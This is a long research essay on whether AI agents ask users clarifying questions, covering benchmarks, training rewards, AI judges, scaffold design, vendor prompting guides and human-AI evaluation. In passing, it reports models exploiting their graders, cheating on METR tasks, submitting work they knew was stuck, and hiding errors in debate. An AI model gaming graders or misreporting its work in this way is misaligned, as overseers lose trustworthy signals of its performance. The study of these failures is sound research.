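A model may fail to ask because it can't tell what is missing. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether models can identify the gap in problems that lack exactly one necessary fact. A simple example is to find how many eggs Janet has left after she eats one, when the starting number isn't given. The model has to pick the useful question from a list. The best models chose correctly more than 90% of the time in school mathematics, but no more than about half the time in logic puzzles and in planning how to stack blocks.

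When Li and colleagues then looked only at logic puzzles that a model could solve once it had the missing fact, its accuracy at choosing which question to ask barely changed. Solving a problem and knowing what to ask about it therefore seem to be partly separate skills, and training on complete problems may improve only the first. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and they chose from a list of options, which is easier than thinking of a question unprompted.

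Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) provide more direct evidence in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 answerable competition mathematics problems, then tested them on their own set of problems made unanswerable by removing necessary information. None of the models refused more than 2% of the unanswerable problems, even though the prompts told them to say "I don't know" when they didn't know.

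The team then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for refusing those. The refusal rate rose to between 73% and 90% in three of the models but stayed at 1% in the smallest. A possible reason, based on Reflection's equation, is that training has no refusals to reinforce if a model never refuses. The change lowered accuracy by up to 5 percentage points on most tests of answerable mathematics, and by up to 10 on a set of only 40 contest problems.

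Refusing is less useful than asking, so Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, rewarded several responses to a problem with a missing premise:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ask for the missing fact | 1.0 |
| Give an answer that depends on the unknown quantity | 0.6 |
| Decline to answer | 0.3 |
| State an assumption and answer | −0.3 |
| Invent the fact silently | −1.0 |

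They scored the trained models on the same five categories. Ordinary training on answerable problems cut the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 22.81 to 8.66. The new method raised it to 51.73. But a simpler reward for saying "I don't know" on unanswerable problems reached 48.72, so most of the improvement probably came from including such problems and giving some credit for spotting them. In a larger model, with 14 billion parameters, the new method beat the simpler one by about 8 points. The models learned early in training to decline to answer, but learned more gradually to ask questions.

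The penalty for stating an assumption makes sense in mathematics, where an invented number makes the answer worthless. But it would suit the factory owner's contract poorly, because a draft that flags its guesses is often the best option there.

Training also affects what a model does after it notices that a question is missing information. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared open reasoning models with non-reasoning versions from the same families. The reasoning models were worse than both the non-reasoning versions and human participants at declining questions they couldn't answer. They typically noted the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but carried on.

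Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four models with a reward that penalized reasoning past that point. Abstention improved by an average of roughly 15 to 18 percentage points, and reasoning became 44% shorter. Training on the same mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions with a plain reward for correct behavior also improved abstention. As in Tong and colleagues' work, changing the tasks seems to have mattered at least as much as refining the reward.

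These models were all fairly small, and most of the training problems were mathematics questions with a fact deleted. Agents built on larger models can ask for help, but they often do so badly. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models 300 database and programming tasks. Each task contained several gaps or contradictions, and an agent could ask a simulated person about them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but 39.3% when it had to work out what to ask. No model solved more than about one in ten of the programming tasks when it had to ask.

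The drop is large partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved by guessing, and because one unresolved gap was enough to fail. The pattern of failures is more informative than the size of the drop. The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing. In 45% of one category of Claude's failures on the database tasks, Claude identified in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

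The team also trained an open model with 32 billion parameters, rewarding it for asking useful questions. The model gained 0.3 for a question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final bonus based on the share of gaps it had found. Both its questions and its success rate improved. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something more general than a few stock questions. However, the test was small, with 30 tasks of each kind.

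Newer models do sometimes ask questions. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) told models to ask before making a plan, such as a set of driving routes, because some of the facts were only in another person's notes. The team used a computer solver to find which hidden facts would change the best plan, then paired those facts with similar ones that would not. In one task, for example, an early return time changed the best routes if it applied to one vehicle but not if it applied to the other.

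When facts were missing, the four models' first plans were impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had all the facts from the start. By asking questions, the models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the similar-looking facts that didn't, so their choice of what to ask about was only slightly better than random.

Some models ask too many questions. In *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing details, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models were the most likely to ask too few. *Asking but Missing* (2026) found that models asked about most database requests, and that most of their questions were relevant, but that they still missed some decisions they should have asked about. These results count against the idea that training has taught every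 model not to ask questions. There is good evidence that answer-only training makes small models less likely to admit that information is missing, but the larger problem for leading models now seems to be choosing what to ask.

Simulated users might not teach that skill well. Tang and colleagues compared them with 19 human participants. In 43% of their replies, the people left out the fact that would have corrected a wrong plan, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. A model that trains with such a cooperative partner may learn that one vague prompt is enough, and then do worse with a busy factory owner.

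### From human raters to AI judges

Automatic checks took people out of the task, and AI judges have since replaced people in much of the grading. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, only on preferences given by people (Ouyang et al., *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, 2022).

Anthropic replaced some of those human comparisons with AI ones. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues gave a model a short list of principles. The model used a principle to criticize and revise its own answers, and the team trained it on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of answers against the principles, and the team used those comparisons to train the reward model. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but for harmlessness they mainly wrote the principles.

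This moves human judgment to an earlier stage, where a few people make general decisions that apply to a very large number of answers. It doesn't by itself favor automation. Those people could write a principle that favors answers that leave important choices to the user, and the judge could apply it more consistently than tired raters would. But someone has to write that principle, and the judge has to identify which choices are important to that user.

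AI judges also extend reinforcement learning to work that test suites can't check. For professional tasks such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations, Reflection used a judge that opened the finished files, checked calculations and sources, and scored them against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. Work that scored above a threshold earned a reward of 1, and all other work earned 0. For some tasks, another AI agent had written the manager's instructions, the reference documents and the rubric, so AI models set the task, did the work and graded it.

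A rubric can be more flexible than a unit test. For the supply contract, it could give points for stating a late-delivery penalty and more points for marking it as something to confirm. But the rubric can't include the owner's answer unless someone writes it in advance. Reflection also searched its tasks for ambiguity and missing information and revised or removed those with problems, so the remaining tasks would seldom have called for a clarifying question.

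People stayed involved mainly by checking the AI judges of Beam's conversations. Every two weeks, Reflection collected human ratings of replies to 200 to 300 prompts, using replies from Beam's latest versions and from other models. Five people rated each pair of replies, and the team averaged the three ratings that agreed most. It used the results to recalibrate the judge that measured progress and the reward model used to train Beam.

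The ratings had to be fresh because people's priorities changed as Beam improved. With early, weak versions, people's preferences depended most on how well a reply covered the request. Later, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more, which might help short clarifying questions. Beam also learned to exploit its graders. In the first version of this training, its scores peaked early and then collapsed.

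By the end, the judge predicted that Beam would beat another open model, GLM-5.2, in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%. AI grading had therefore probably not drifted far from human opinion overall. However, a well-calibrated judge also reproduces the raters' blind spots, including their difficulty in recognizing a useful question.

### Helping people grade

Other researchers have tried to make human raters better at grading instead of replacing them. In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw these critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. The models also seemed able to detect some flaws that their critiques left out, which limits how far raters can rely on them.

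McAleese and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to programming in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Reviewers preferred the trained model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors, but the model sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so their contribution was to reject false alarms.

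In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find the answer alone can still recognize the better argument. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. Model judges reached 76%, compared with 48% without help.

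The stories gave debaters passages to quote, which many real disputes lack. A dishonest debater can also hide a mistake in an argument so long that its opponent can't find the mistake. To address this, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a debate in which one model breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. The method's mathematical guarantee depends on assumptions about the argument, such as that tiny changes in those estimates wouldn't change its conclusion.

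Critiques and debate augment the judgment of the person grading, but they don't necessarily lead to a model that augments anyone else's. Better grading could just as well produce an agent that people can safely leave alone, and for routine contracts that may be what the owner wants. A critic also wouldn't help a hired rater judge whether the owner's factory could survive a penalty of ten percent a week. The owner knows her finances but may not notice the penalty clause. A critic that flagged it before she signed would help her decide for herself whether to accept it.

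## How agent software decides when to involve the user

A model that has learned to ask good questions can only reach the user if the scaffold provides a way. Developers can rewrite a scaffold much faster than they can retrain a model, so if the scaffold is what keeps agents from consulting people, the problem should be fairly easy to fix.

### Inside a scaffold

Suppose the factory owner asks a coding agent for a script that lists late orders, again without saying whether "late" refers to the shipping date or the delivery date.

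The product's developer writes system instructions in advance, and the model processes them before the user's request. These instructions may specify when the model should consult the user, who usually has no say in them.

The model then works in a loop. It requests an action, such as opening the order file or running a draft of the script, and the software carries out the action and returns the result. The model uses that result to choose its next action. Because the results come from files and programs, the loop can repeat hundreds of times without input from a person. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code contrasts the product with a chatbot that answers and waits, since the user can "watch, redirect, or step away entirely." An owner who is watching might notice the script sorting by shipping date and interrupt, but if she has stepped away, she will find out later or not at all.

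The loop also needs a stopping rule. In a common design, the loop ends when the model writes a message without requesting another action. The software therefore treats finishing the job, giving up and asking a question the same way, by stopping the work and returning control to the user. As a result, an instruction meant to keep the model from giving up can also suppress its questions.

A separate tool for questions avoids this problem. Trinh and colleagues note that Claude Code has one. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide to the company's newest models, describes a version that lets the model send the owner a question about dates and continue with any work that doesn't depend on her answer. This makes questions less disruptive, since she can reply when it suits her and less of the work has to wait. But a model may not use a tool like this. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends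 a tool for showing the user messages in the middle of a task, and warns that the model rarely uses it unless the system instructions say to.

Some scaffolds add a plan review, in which the agent describes what it intends to do and the user accepts the plan or sends it back. If the plan says "select orders shipped after the due date," a user who defines late orders differently can correct it before the agent writes any code. But the user probably won't notice that the agent had to choose a definition if the plan says only "select late orders."

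Approval prompts come later, when the software pauses to ask permission before a particular action. They don't depend on the model noticing its own uncertainty, because the software can require approval for every command of a certain kind. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives the example of an agent that finds a business overspending on software subscriptions. The business would probably want to approve any cancellations first. With the late-orders script, though, the owner could approve every command the agent runs and still get the wrong list.

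In August 2026 Anthropic replaced approval prompts with automated checks as the default for most Claude Code subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of prompts but rejected 39% of plans. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading the prompts. Rejecting a plan may also mean only that the user wants a small change. Still, a plan gives people something to disagree with, and removing plan review would probably take more decisions away from them than removing approval prompts does.

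### What developers' guides recommend

AI companies publish prompting guides with sample instructions that developers can paste into their own agents. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, for a model from April 2025, recommends telling agents to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved" so that they don't hand back control too early. OpenAI combined this with reminders to look things up instead of guessing and to plan each step. The three instructions together raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by close to 20%. OpenAI writes that they turned a chatbot-like model into a much more "eager" agent.

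That result shows that a few sentences can strongly affect a finished model. It doesn't show that persisting works better than asking, because the model had nobody to ask during the test. In the prompt that produced the best score, OpenAI told the model that it already had everything it needed.

A sample instruction in OpenAI's *GPT-5 for coding cheatsheet* goes further, telling the model, "Do not ask the human to confirm or clarify assumptions." It tells the model to choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it and document it for the user afterward, because the model can always adjust later. But the same page advises developers to specify when the agent should check in with the user. According to The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications*, OpenAI's longer guide suggests ways to reduce unnecessary questions but also recommends clear stopping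 points and a distinction between safe and risky actions. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI told developers to state explicitly when a coding agent should continue and when it should ask for help.

In its guide to GPT-6.2, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. For longer tasks, OpenAI suggests letting the model make reasonable assumptions, and supplies a prompt that begins "Bias towards action." After training, then, the model consults people more than OpenAI thinks some developers will want, and the added prompt makes it consult them less. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training has simply taught models to leave people out.

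Anthropic has found that, deep into a long session, Claude Fable 5 occasionally pauses to ask permission when it already has enough information to proceed. For agents that run unattended, Anthropic suggests telling the model, "The user is not watching in real time and cannot answer questions mid-task." The model should then take reversible actions without asking, and stop only when the task is complete or it needs something only the user can provide.

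This makes sense when the user is away. But Milco, in *Proceed Without Asking*, reports finding nearly the same words in Claude Code's system instructions on a personal computer, with Claude Code set to manual approval. If so, the instructions treated the user as unable to answer even though the user was there approving commands. Milco added a counter-instruction to a settings file. This is one user's report, and Milco suspected that Anthropic might be including the text only for some accounts.

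Anthropic also publishes instructions that favor restraint. Its Fable 5 guide tells the model to "Report your findings and stop" when a user is describing a problem or thinking out loud. For very hard tasks, the guide recommends letting the model define the scope and ask clarifying questions before it starts. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers its current models, gives two opposite sample instructions. With one, a model that is unsure what the user wants infers the most useful action and takes it. With the other, it offers information and recommendations without changing any files. The developer chooses between them, and the agent's user may never know there was a choice.

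The same page has firmer advice for actions that other people will see or that are hard to undo. A sample instruction has the agent ask before sending messages, deleting files or changing shared systems. For agents that handle payments, Anthropic recommends having the model prepare the payment and letting a person release it, even if someone tells the model they have already approved it. An agent following this advice could draft the factory owner's supply contract freely but would have to ask before emailing it to her customer.

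Both companies' newest guides rely heavily on whether an action is reversible. That roughly fits the earlier comparison of downsides, since a wrong guess does little harm when it is easy to undo. But people can only undo mistakes they notice. The owner could switch her script from shipping dates to delivery dates in a minute, but if she didn't know it used the wrong ones, she might spend months complaining to the wrong freight company.

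The guides partly allow for this. OpenAI has the model stop for "a decision that the user needs to resolve" and state its assumptions, and Anthropic has it pause for input only the user can provide. Those exceptions help only if the model treats the meaning of "late" as such a decision. Otherwise it acts on its best guess of what the user wants, as Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes.

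### Product or model?

Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index found that Claude decided more by itself in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, mainly because people delegated more on the same tasks and partly because the mix of outputs was different. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 types of output compared. The overall gap was 0.37 points on a five-point scale, rising to 0.53 for scripts and code snippets.

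Claude Code users also choose stronger models. Opus, one of Anthropic's most capable models, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. The gap in behavior shrinks to 0.26 points when both products run Sonnet, so the choice of model may explain about 30% of it. Training alone can't explain why the same model behaves so differently in two products.

The remaining gap reflects both the software and the habits of the people who choose it. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their Claude sessions and found that these habits vary even within occupations. After adjustment for occupation, the share of sessions that took place in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower for women than for men, and the share that were automated was 7.3 points lower. Women also tended to work with Claude more iteratively. Some of the difference in automation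 may result from women using Claude Code less. Still, the figures suggest that Claude Code users differ from chat users in more than their choice of program.

The comparison may also understate the effect of an agent scaffold, because Cowork is itself an agent. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* likens using it to agreeing on a final result with a capable colleague and then letting the colleague work. Claude Code would probably differ more from chat alone than from Cowork.

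The data also don't show whether Claude Code users minded being consulted less. Someone who asks for a blog post in a single prompt may not want to choose its structure.

### Giving coding agents a chance to ask

Experiments can avoid self-selection because researchers choose the scaffold and keep the model the same. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified as a vague summary. Agents worked from the full description, the summary alone, or the summary with a simulated user who knew the full description.

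Agents solved up to 74% more of the vague problems when they were required to ask questions than when they couldn't ask. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, while Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, reached only 54% of its own. The simulated user knew which files needed changing, which a real user often wouldn't.

Without an instruction to interact, the models almost never asked questions. The team therefore gave each model a mixture of vague and complete problem descriptions under three instructions of increasing strength. The neutral instruction said the model could ask if anything was unclear, the moderate one told it to check that it had all the necessary information before proceeding, and the strong one said that asking was critical to success. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of vague problems on which the model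 failed to ask, and the second is the share of complete ones on which it asked needlessly.

| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 90% / 2% | 66% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
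| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

The same change in wording had effects that varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 went from missing most of the vague problems to missing few, but it also asked more needless questions. Llama began asking about nearly everything. DeepSeek asked less as the encouragement to ask grew stronger, and Qwen never asked, even though its programming ability was close to Claude Sonnet 4's. A developer can't count on one sentence in the system instructions to produce good judgment about when to ask, so training matters as well. However, the team counted only questions in the first three turns, and all these models are now old.

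*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent could question a simulated client without limit, then had to build the software without further help. A task counted as a success only if the software passed every test.

GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 6% of the tasks when it couldn't ask questions, 49% when it could question the client, and 75% when it received the complete requirements at the start. GLM-5.3 Flash succeeded on 5%, 39% and 71%, respectively. Even GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, succeeded on only 67% after asking questions.

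Those gains are large, but they don't all come from learning what the client cared about. The tests required each program to start in a particular way and use particular inputs and outputs, and an agent that couldn't ask might have had to guess some of these. A real client might have accepted another format. The simulated client was also unusually helpful, since a second AI agent checked its replies for accuracy and completeness before the coding agent saw them.

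The best moment to ask depends partly on what the agent has already seen. In the real Upwork conversations, Li and colleagues found that an average of 69.2% of the requirements clients revealed after their initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, which supports asking early. But Trinh and colleagues found that an agent can't identify most gaps from the request alone. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in their database tasks when it could explore the database and related information, but 11% when it had only the task description and someone to ask.

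An agent should therefore investigate before it asks. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder while asking about four questions per task instead of six. For the late-orders script, an agent that opened the order file would see separate columns for shipping and delivery dates, and could then ask the owner which date to use.

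Asking more questions doesn't keep improving the result. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used one model to write questions and another to do the programming. Removing details from the problem descriptions had cut the programming model's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Additional questions often stopped helping or made results worse, possibly because the answers added irrelevant material. Some questions also asked for things a user was unlikely to know, such as a program's internal state.

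The team then trained a small model to ask for information that affected success and that users could plausibly supply. With the small model's questions, the programming model solved 36.8% of the vague problems, about the same as with questions from GPT-5. The small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per problem, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. A developer could add such a model to a scaffold without retraining the model that writes the code.

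The same model can ask better questions when the software around it changes how it looks for them. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that first searches broadly for possible questions and then filters out the unnecessary ones. With the same underlying model, this method found more of the needed questions than the scaffolds of Claude Code and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and had a better overall balance between missed and needless questions. The test used programming problems with a known set of useful questions, so it doesn't show how the method would handle a request like the factory owner's.

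## Benchmarks that test AI alone and benchmarks that test people with AI

Developers mostly use solo evaluations to compare finished models. These tests give a model a task to do without a person's help and score what it produces. They clearly miss qualities that matter when people work with AI, but it is much less certain that this leads developers to neglect those qualities.

### One coding task, from request to score

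In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study that includes a typical coding task. The maintainers of stdlib-js, a large open-source JavaScript library, wanted a function that extracts part of a text without splitting anything a reader would see as a single character. This is harder than it sounds, because a computer may store one emoji, such as a family of four, as several units, and JavaScript's built-in function can split it. The request gives the new function's name and its three inputs (the text, a start and an end) and links to some related code.

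METR gave this request to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, along with a copy of the library from before a human programmer solved the problem. After the agent submitted its code, METR ran 26 tests that the programmer had written and the agent had not seen. In one test, the text is a tulip, a pizza and a pointing hand, and the function has to return the pizza. An agent gets credit only if its code passes every test.

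This task has no user to answer the agent's questions. METR read every request in the study to make sure that an agent could fulfill it without private knowledge, which is fair to the agent but removes most reasons to ask anything. This request still leaves open how to handle negative positions, which must count back from the end of the text to pass the hidden tests. The agent guessed correctly, probably because JavaScript's built-in function works that way.

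The tests also can't detect code that is correct but clumsy. At one point the agent adds 1 to a count and then checks whether the result is zero, which is impossible. A maintainer would probably want that check removed, but it won't make any test fail.

### What automatic scoring misses

METR ran the agent on 18 such tasks from two libraries. Its code passed all the human-written tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that a maintainer could not accept any of them without substantial extra work.

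Four of those 15 submissions had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. One also had a fault in its core function that the human's tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each of the four. The original programmers had averaged 1.3 hours per task, so someone who started from the agent's draft might still have saved time. That saving is what a programmer working with the agent would care about most, but neither the test score nor the reviewers' verdict measures it.

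The repair times are rough guesses by people who don't maintain the libraries, and these libraries have unusually strict standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also long out of date. But the gap doesn't seem limited to that model. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this type.

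Human review makes the grading more realistic, but the agent still works alone. A benchmark scored entirely by maintainers would be a better test of automation, because it would reward agents for writing code that a maintainer can accept without further work.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure comes from self-contained tasks much like this one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. The curve has roughly this form:

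P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 12 hours and, to keep the arithmetic simple, b is 1. The model would then succeed on 92% of one-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

This number is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than the people did. It also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a day's work in any job. The people METR times are new to the project, and an employee who knows it would be faster. Nearly all the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas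 most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

Horizons have grown so fast that METR has struggled to find tasks long enough to measure them. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on just 5 of those. Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust.

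In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months, or increase about tenfold each year. This doubling time is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

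Kinniment and colleagues also tested judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they had models design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both are still solo tests, since they measure whether a model can exercise judgment in someone's place. In a team test, METR's researchers would have received the models' ideas, and the test would have measured whether they then designed better evaluations. That could happen even if none of the models' designs was usable as it stood.

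Success on tidy tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimated METR horizons with figures OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the METR horizons from a separate index of ability. But a large gap would make sense, because real work includes missing context and changing goals, which METR deliberately excludes from its tasks.

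### The case for testing people and AI together

In *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue that benchmarks direct research, so the field should use "centaur evaluations", which test people and AI on tasks they solve together. On the project's web page, *AI should not be an imitation game* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab), Haupt reasons that if developers measure how well models do human tasks, they will improve the models at those tasks and not at working with people.

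A centaur evaluation treats the quality of the result as a function of two inputs:

Y = f(K, L)

K is the computing budget, L is the number of minutes a person spends, and Y is the team's performance. The tester measures the person alone, f(0, L), the AI alone, f(K, 0), and the two together, f(K, L). Suppose the factory owner spends an hour writing a supply contract, which experts score at 55 out of 100. The AI alone scores 80, and the AI with an hour of her time scores 90. Working together adds 10 points to the AI's score and 35 to hers. The tester can also vary L. If the team scores 89 with ten minutes of her time, the other fifty minutes add only one point, and a good assistant would let her spend them running the factory.

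Benchmarks that test people with AI are more neutral than their advocates' language suggests. Suppose a person spends an hour working with an AI and they score 90 together. If the AI also scored 90 alone, the test would show that her hour was wasted and would support full automation. A team can also score high when the model does everything and the person just clicks "accept." Comparing the team's score with the AI's solo score would reveal this, but a tester would need other measures to find out whether she understood what she was accepting.

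Solo scores can also make a useful assistant look worthless. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) criticizes a laboratory safety benchmark whose creators considered models unsafe to deploy partly because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Suppose a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same hazard only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time, compared with 20% for the researcher alone. But the gain depends heavily on which hazards the AI catches. With the same 70% solo score, the team would still miss 20% if the AI found only hazards the researcher would have found anyway, and would miss none if it caught everything the researcher overlooked.

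In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that current benchmarks mostly reward confident, definitive answers and seldom test whether a model asks good questions, adapts to a partner or helps someone learn. They also cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which maximizing an AI's accuracy could make the human-AI team perform worse. They propose measuring the team's results, the effects on the person (including learning, appropriate trust and a sense of control), and how smoothly the two work together.

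They don't want to abolish solo tests. A self-driving car, for example, obviously needs one. They propose three tiers:

1. Solo benchmarks screen for basic ability because they are fast and cheap.
2. Tests with simulated people help developers improve a model's collaboration between versions.
3. Tests with real participants come before deployment, or when researchers need a baseline for a new field.

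The obvious objection is that testing people with AI takes more time and money. Researchers have to get ethical approval, recruit participants and wait for them to finish, while an automatic benchmark can run overnight. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers could share testing platforms, and that most versions of a model would never need the more expensive tests. They point to LMArena, the crowdsourced comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena, and to companies that recruit patients for clinical trials. LMArena is a weak precedent, since choosing between two answers takes far less effort than working on a contract with a model for an afternoon. But the objection may also overstate the expense of people. KOLAB, a recent study, paid 50 professionals $100 each, plus bonuses, for two recorded sessions of work with AI, but ran GPT-6 Astra on only about half of its forecasting examples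 because of the cost.

People also differ in skill and motivation, which makes results noisy and hard to reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues answer that experimenters have long dealt with this by using large enough samples and having each participant work under several conditions. They add that a model's ability to adapt to different people is worth measuring in itself. They concede that experimenters need to account early on for how good each participant already is at working with AI. Otherwise, a model could appear to be a better partner only because the people who worked with it were more skilled at using AI.

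Some might say that all this is just human-computer interaction research, and that field's established methods seem quite adequate for the third tier. The second tier is a new problem because those methods rely on surveys, trained observers and participants who think aloud, none of which would work for a leaderboard with hundreds of remote entries. Developers would need signals that are easier to collect, such as patterns in usage logs, and would have to confirm that those signals measure real collaboration before training a model on them.

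Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with real programming problems. Some participants would work alone and others with an AI, either live or by handing work back and forth. The AI would also work alone. Each person would solve problems unaided before and after, to show whether they had learned anything.

### A scripted user at the command line

*REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed tests in the second tier. It consists of 101 tasks, such as analyzing data or repairing software, for agents that work through a computer's command line. Each task has a solo version, in which the agent gets complete instructions at the start, and a collaborative version, in which a simulated user follows a script and reveals the same requirements gradually. The simulated user also sometimes corrects the agent, changes a constraint or decides whether to authorize something.

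The same automatic check scores the finished work in both versions. In the collaborative version, Liu and colleagues also grade the agent's conduct on five dimensions: whether the user can understand its actions, whether the user can redirect it, whether it notices and recovers from failures, whether it is honest about risks and limits, and whether it leaves dangerous decisions to the user. Some of the scripted situations are traps, including one in which the user asks the agent to bundle up sensitive files and presents this as a normal work habit.

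The team tested 11 models in three scaffolds, for a total of 33 configurations. These are the results for six of the models in Claude Code:

| Model | Solo task success | Task success with user | Collaboration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.2% | 58.4% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56.4% | 57.4% | 53.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 49.5% | 46.5% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.6% | 45.5% | 14.7% |
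| Kimi K3 | 42.6% | 51.5% | 41.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.7% | 31.7% | 23.1% |

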